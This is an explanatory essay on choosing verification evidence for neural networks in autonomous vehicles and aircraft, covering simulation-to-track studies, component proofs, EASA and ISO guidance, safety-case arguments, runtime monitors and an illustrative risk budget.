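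Comparisons with real vehicles are rarer. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They varied when the pedestrian starts to walk, how far she gets before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. They then repeated selected scenarios at the site with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track.

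Those percentages probably come from only a few runs, because track tests are expensive. The smallest counts that fit are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. With 14 successes in 15 independent runs, the true share could be as low as 72 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The study is still valuable because it tested whether dangerous simulated scenarios help engineers choose what to try on the track, and most of them did.

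In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) could run many more physical tests because they used a one-sixteenth-scale model car. The car drove around a track while software distorted its camera images with noise, blur, artificial fog or patterns designed to mislead the network, and they repeated every test in simulation. In nearly 60 per cent of the 321 pairs of runs, the real and simulated outcomes had the same severity rating. Noise, blur and similar distortions caused more failures on the real track, while the misleading patterns were more effective in the simulator.

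The most informative cases for an assessor are probably the 86 in which the simulated car completed the track without a failure. The physical car failed in 25 of them, or 29 per cent. Stocco and colleagues could predict most of these failures from the network's uncertainty in the simulator, which they measured by how much its output varied when they randomly switched off some neurons. Repeating only the half of the tests with the highest uncertainty on the physical car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures.

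They trained separate copies of each network for the simulator and the real track, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the simulator. A model car on a single track is also weak evidence about full-size cars. Still, the 29 per cent is a reason to check how well a simulator predicts physical results before relying on millions of its runs.

### Comparison with a component proof

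The three ways of spending verification time give an assessor different things:

| | Random runs | Directed search | Component proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The simulated closed loop, in a sample of scenarios | The simulated closed loop, mainly near suspected failures | The network alone, for every input in X |
| If it finds a failure | A run that violates the system requirement | A run that violates the system requirement | An input with a wrong output, which may be harmless |
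| If it finds none | A limit on the failure rate for that simulator and mix | No limit on the failure rate | The network property holds throughout X |
| Main work for people | Building the simulator and justifying the mix | Building the simulator and choosing the margin | Writing the property and justifying X |

The computing time needed for random runs depends mostly on how rare they must show failures to be. In real time, the 4,000 TaxiNet runs of 30 seconds each would take 33 hours on one computer. A batch of 1.5 million would take about 520 days, or a little over five days on a hundred computers, which a large company can afford. The 3 billion runs needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion would take nearly three years on a thousand computers. The time needed for a proof doesn't increase with the rarity of the failure it has to exclude, and for networks as small as those of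 ACAS Xu, current tools often need only seconds.

Unlike a component proof, a limit from random runs applies directly to the system requirement. Every run already includes models of the network, the controller and the brakes, so nobody has to show how they combine. But a wrong braking figure in the simulator undermines every run, just as it undermines a safety argument built on a proof.

When a developer retrains the network, they can reuse the scenarios that caused failures to test the new version. These scenarios can also suggest properties to prove. After the TaxiNet study, for example, an engineer could require that the estimated position change by no more than a stated amount as the aircraft's shadow moves across the image. A tool could try to prove this for every shadow position that an image generator can produce, including those that the 4,000 runs missed.

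## Deciding what evidence to ask for first

An assessor can rarely choose freely between proofs, simulations and track tests, because standards and regulators already call for certain evidence. Under most of them, the developer should analyse the whole system before deciding how good the network has to be.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods, so it applies to the component rather than the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and addresses the vehicle's behaviour. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), UL 4600 requires evidence for every safety claim and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A developer who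 followed ISO/IEC 24029-2 perfectly would have one item of evidence for such a case.

Aviation has more detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a safety assessment of every system that uses AI, according to the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Developers first work out how the system's function could fail and how serious each failure would be. They then set safety objectives, sketch an architecture and list the ways the network itself can fail. If the assessment must be quantitative, the network's performance figures must give a cautious estimate of how likely each network failure is.

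EASA also wants developers to analyse how the software that uses the network's output changes those probabilities. For example, a network might miss a vehicle in 1 per cent of images, while the braking software fails only if the network misses it five times in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of this would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If low sun causes most of the misses, they come in long runs and the probability could be close to 1 per cent. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart, and EASA cautions that such figures are averages.

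EASA also expects evidence about the trained network, which it calls learning assurance. This includes evidence of the network's stability and robustness, terms that can confuse readers of the verification literature. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) uses "stability" for the network's response to small changes around the training data, which verification researchers call local robustness, and "robustness" for its response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. An assessor who reads "robustness verified" in an aircraft file should ask which meaning the developer intends.

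If the learning assurance is incomplete, EASA allows the developer to compensate for part of the gap by changing the system's architecture, for example by adding a runtime monitor. It does not allow this for an incomplete safety assessment. This is probably the most useful rule in the concept paper for an assessor, because it determines which evidence to insist on when a developer cannot supply everything.

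The guidance also limits where developers may use networks. Aviation engineers assign software a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept machine learning in aircraft only at level C or below. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has set the same limit in its draft standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), add that developers must still assess the hazards of the whole system, and that the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The standard would therefore exclude the cruise-control networks that Teuber and colleagues trained by trial and error, even though a proof covers nearly all of their operating range.

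Cofer, who works for the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, proposes allowing networks up to level A if they have only a few well-defined sensor inputs and the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour, for instance with formal methods. For level D, he suggests testing the network as a black box. His proposal would rely more on proofs where they are feasible and needed, whereas the current limits keep networks out of the most critical functions, even small ones that a tool can verify completely. EASA's caution is understandable, since it has little operational experience with such systems and says it will revisit the limit.

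Much of this is still changing, so an assessor should check which version a developer has followed. SAE and EUROCAE had planned to publish their standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply this general framework to the separate fields of aviation. A list of recent work that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference includes only the first proposal. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present, and took comments until 12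 August.

### What EASA and Collins Aerospace learned about formal methods

In a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined what formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. They used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so the network does not control anything in flight.

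According to the summary in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help meet several key objectives of the concept paper. They can assess whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality. The main reservation was that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

One property in the demonstration was monotonicity, which *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) also expresses mathematically for a network of this type. For a bearing, monotonicity could mean that stronger signs of wear never increase the estimated remaining life. This is a better property than many in the verification literature because it comes from knowledge of how bearings fail.

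Whether such proofs make the aircraft safer depends on how the maintenance staff use the estimate. Suppose they replace a bearing when the network estimates it has 100 hours left, and a tool has proved that sensor noise changes the estimate by at most 10 hours. They can allow for the noise by replacing the bearing at 110 hours instead. But if the network always overestimates by 150 hours, the bearing will fail when the estimate is 150 hours, before they replace it. The network is still stable and monotone, because adding 150 hours to every correct estimate affects neither property. Someone therefore has to compare the estimates with how long real bearings last.

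ForMuLA therefore gives good reason to accept formal proofs as evidence for particular objectives, but not to treat them as a substitute for the others. EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022. The test cases EASA lists for that project are drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, aircraft inspection by camera, and transcription of air traffic control messages.

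### Putting a network proof into a safety case

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, distinguish the safety of a system in an open environment from whether a trained model's properties stay within certain bounds. They consider the two closely related, because engineers have to match the tolerances on the model to the rest of the system. A safety case therefore has to include every step between the proof about the model and a hazard.

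Consider the car with adaptive cruise control, whose network receives the gap and the closing speed and chooses an acceleration. A weak argument would be:

1. A tool has proved that the network is locally robust around 10,000 recorded states.
2. The network is therefore reliable.
3. The car therefore keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

The first statement may be true, but a network that always accelerates is also locally robust. Nobody can check the second step because "reliable" isn't defined. The third step leaves out the sensors, the brakes and the other driver.

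A repaired version starts from the hazard and uses a different proof:

1. **Hazard:** the car hits the vehicle ahead because the cruise control accelerates or does not brake hard enough.
2. **Claim about the system:** at gaps of up to 100 metres, the network's commands do not cause this hazard, provided that the assumptions below hold.
3. **Claim about permitted actions:** a car that always obeys the control envelope never touches the vehicle ahead. The evidence is a proof from the equations of motion.
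4. **Claim about the network:** in every state from which full braking would still avoid contact, the network chooses only actions that the envelope permits. The evidence is the component proof, which a certificate checker has confirmed.

The assumptions need evidence of their own, and the developer has to plan for the possibility that they fail:

| Assumption | Evidence | Protection if it fails |
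|---|---|---|
| The measured closing speed is within 1 m/s of the true one | Track tests in each kind of weather | A second sensor; the car brakes if the two disagree |
| Full braking gives at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests on wet roads with worn tyres | Cruise control switches off near freezing point |
| A control step takes at most 0.7 s | Timing analysis of the software | A timer starts the brakes |
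| The running software chooses the same acceleration as the verified network, to within 0.05 m/s² | Analysis of rounding and conversion | Slack in the component proof |
| The vehicle ahead does not brake | None | None |

In this version, the component proof supports the fourth claim. Without the proof, the assessor would have to estimate from tests how often the network breaks the envelope, but can leave that failure out of the calculation as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Suppose the sensor error exceeds its limit once in a million hours, the brakes fall short once in two million, and a control step takes too long once in five million. Together these happen at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 times per million hours.

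The last row makes that number useless for now, because vehicles ahead brake every few minutes. The developer has to derive a new envelope that allows for this braking and repeat the component proof. An assessor can find this problem in five minutes with the repaired argument but cannot see it in the weak one.

In its conference paper, EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask how an applicant's evidence is linked to the safety assessment. It also proposes a rule for AI-based tools that could apply to network verifiers. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody independently checks everything it produces, but it does if people rely on its output without such a check. By that standard, an assessor has much less work to do for a verifier with a certificate checker than for one whose answer has to be taken on trust.

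### System tests, network checks or runtime protection

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues recommend analysing and testing the whole system before the network. For the network, they would start formal verification only when searches for failures find nothing more. This can save weeks of trying to prove a false property, because a search can often refute one in minutes.

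They also doubt that a perfect network exists for any real-world task, since failures are so easy to find. They therefore aim for statistical guarantees and measure a network by the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn at random from inputs as they occur in use. A robustness proof around recorded images does not provide this probability. However, their doubts about formal methods rest partly on the size of modern networks, and that reason largely doesn't apply to a controller with a few hundred neurons.

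The case for examining the network separately comes from how engineers approve ordinary aircraft software. They trace each piece of code to a requirement, which exposes code that serves none, and they measure how much of the code the tests have run. Cofer points out that neither check works for a neural network. Engineers can't trace an individual weight to a requirement, and a few tests are enough to activate every neuron. A system test reveals unintended behaviour only if it happens to produce the input that triggers it, so something else must replace these checks. Grese and Pasareanu therefore treat verification of the trained model as a separate step, which developers can do with tests or formal methods.

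Cofer gives an example from a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verification tool Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is dangerously close and flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers would want to know this before building a full simulation. The example supports checking properties that matter for collision avoidance, but it gives no reason to start with local robustness.

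One argument for building runtime protection first is that it works whatever caused the network's mistake, even after the developer retrains the network. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid another aircraft. Separate software predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan, then chose a plan. The scenarios included a moving storm and a network the engineers had deliberately made defective.

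This protection depends on the quality of the information it receives. The National Academies warn that a car may judge whether it is still in its operational design domain using the same imperfect machine vision it uses to drive. A monitor that uses the camera to detect fog can miss the fog for the same reason that the network misses the car in front. EASA considers it relatively simple to monitor the limits of a few measured inputs, but much harder to monitor those of images.

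The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because they differ mainly on how to spend the time left after a hazard assessment. The assessment takes weeks rather than months, and without it nobody knows what a monitor should prevent or which property to prove.

### An invented budget

Suppose a developer has six months before certification, and the assessor puts the system's total risk at 100 units. Small changes to the network's inputs cause 10 of those units, so even a perfect robustness proof can remove at most 10. Six months of testing and fixing would remove 30 units of risk, whatever its cause. If the developer can do only one, testing is clearly better.

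The time needed for the proof can change this. Suppose the campaign removes 5 per cent of the risk for each month of testing and the proof takes one month. The developer could then do the proof and test for five months:

10 + 25% × 90 = 32.5 units

That is slightly better than testing alone. If the proof takes three months, the total falls to 10 + 15% × 90 = 23.5 units. The proof is worth including only if it takes less than about a month and a half and covers nearly all the small-perturbation errors. A one-month proof that removes only 5 units gives a total of 5 + 25% × 95 = 28.75, which is less than testing alone.

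Now suppose the network is the controller and its decisions account for 60 of the 100 units. A proof that it obeys a control envelope can remove up to 60, which brings the total removed to 60 + 15% × 40 = 66 units even if the proof takes three months. If sensor errors and gaps in the model limit the proof to 30, the total is still 30 + 15% × 70 = 40.5, so the proof should come first.

A good monitor would reverse the order again. If it prevents 90 per cent of the harm from the controller's decisions, the network accounts for 6 of the whole system's 46 units. The proof can then remove at most 6 units, while six months of testing would remove 30 per cent of the 46, or 13.8.

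Nobody has such exact numbers in practice, but a developer can estimate the network's share of failures by rerunning simulated failures with the true values in place of the network's estimates, as Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did for TaxiNet. The developer could also rerun each failure with tiny changes to the images to estimate how many failures are due to small perturbations. If a failure usually disappears, it probably depended on small details in the images, but if it persists, it has another cause, such as a shadow.

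The example also simplifies what a proof does. If the network already has the property, a successful proof removes the assessor's doubt about the danger without reducing the danger itself. If the proof fails and the developer then repairs the fault, the system becomes safer. Either benefit can justify the effort, but an assessor should be clear about which one the developer is claiming.

### What to request in three common cases

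The assessor should first ask for the system requirement, the operating conditions and the list of hazards, whatever the network does. EASA similarly suggests that aviation authorities ask about the intended function, the operating limits, the human role and the available evidence before they discuss the details of approval. The next request depends on the type of network.

For a controller with a few measured inputs, the first evidence to ask for is a control envelope and a proof that the network obeys it everywhere in its operating range. Current tools can often produce the proof quickly, and a failed attempt shows where the network needs retraining. The next is closed-loop simulations with sensor errors, delays and worn brakes, since the proof only assumes limits for these.

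If nobody knows a suitable envelope for the plant, closed-loop analysis and falsification should come first because they need only the requirement. If a simple, verified monitor already checks every command and the fallback is safe in all conditions, testing that monitor is more urgent than verifying the network. Neither proofs nor simulations can replace measurements on the real machine, because both take the braking distance and the sensor error from a model.

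For a perception network, the first thing to ask is how much error the rest of the system can tolerate, and in which situations. The next things to ask for are tests of the network in those situations, on real images from each operating condition, and a search for failures of the complete system. Local robustness proofs can wait until these results show that small changes to the image cause dangerous errors.

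Robustness proofs become more urgent if somebody might attack the camera image. A proof over generated images can also deserve higher priority if the developer has good evidence that the generator matches the real camera. Both proofs and simulations still require somebody to collect data where the system will operate. If the recorded images contain no snow, a robustness proof for every one of them and a million simulated approaches in clear weather would not show how the system performs in snow.

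A large end-to-end model turns camera images directly into driving decisions, so engineers have no intermediate distance estimate for which to derive a tolerance. The National Academies conclude that formal robustness methods do not scale to large networks and that verification has to rely on testing. The assessor should therefore ask first for protection that does not depend on the model, such as a radar-based monitor that can stop the car. A proof is worth requesting for the monitor, which may be small enough to verify completely. The assessor should then ask for closed-loop tests with the monitor both on and off, because a good monitor could otherwise hide that the model keeps making dangerous decisions.

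This order depends on having a safe fallback, such as a delivery robot stopping on the pavement. An aircraft close to landing has no such option, and a backup controller that has to land it needs nearly as much evidence as the model. In that case the developer may have to restrict the operating conditions or split the system so that a smaller network makes the critical decision. The advice for controllers with a few inputs then applies to that network.

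The assessor also has to expect a model of this size to fail in ways that neither the proofs nor the tests have revealed. EASA asks developers to decide before approval which data the system will record in service and which thresholds will show that a design assumption no longer holds. For the car, that could mean recording every intervention by the monitor and withdrawing the model from service if interventions exceed a limit, say two per thousand hours, which the developer should have to set before the first car is sold.
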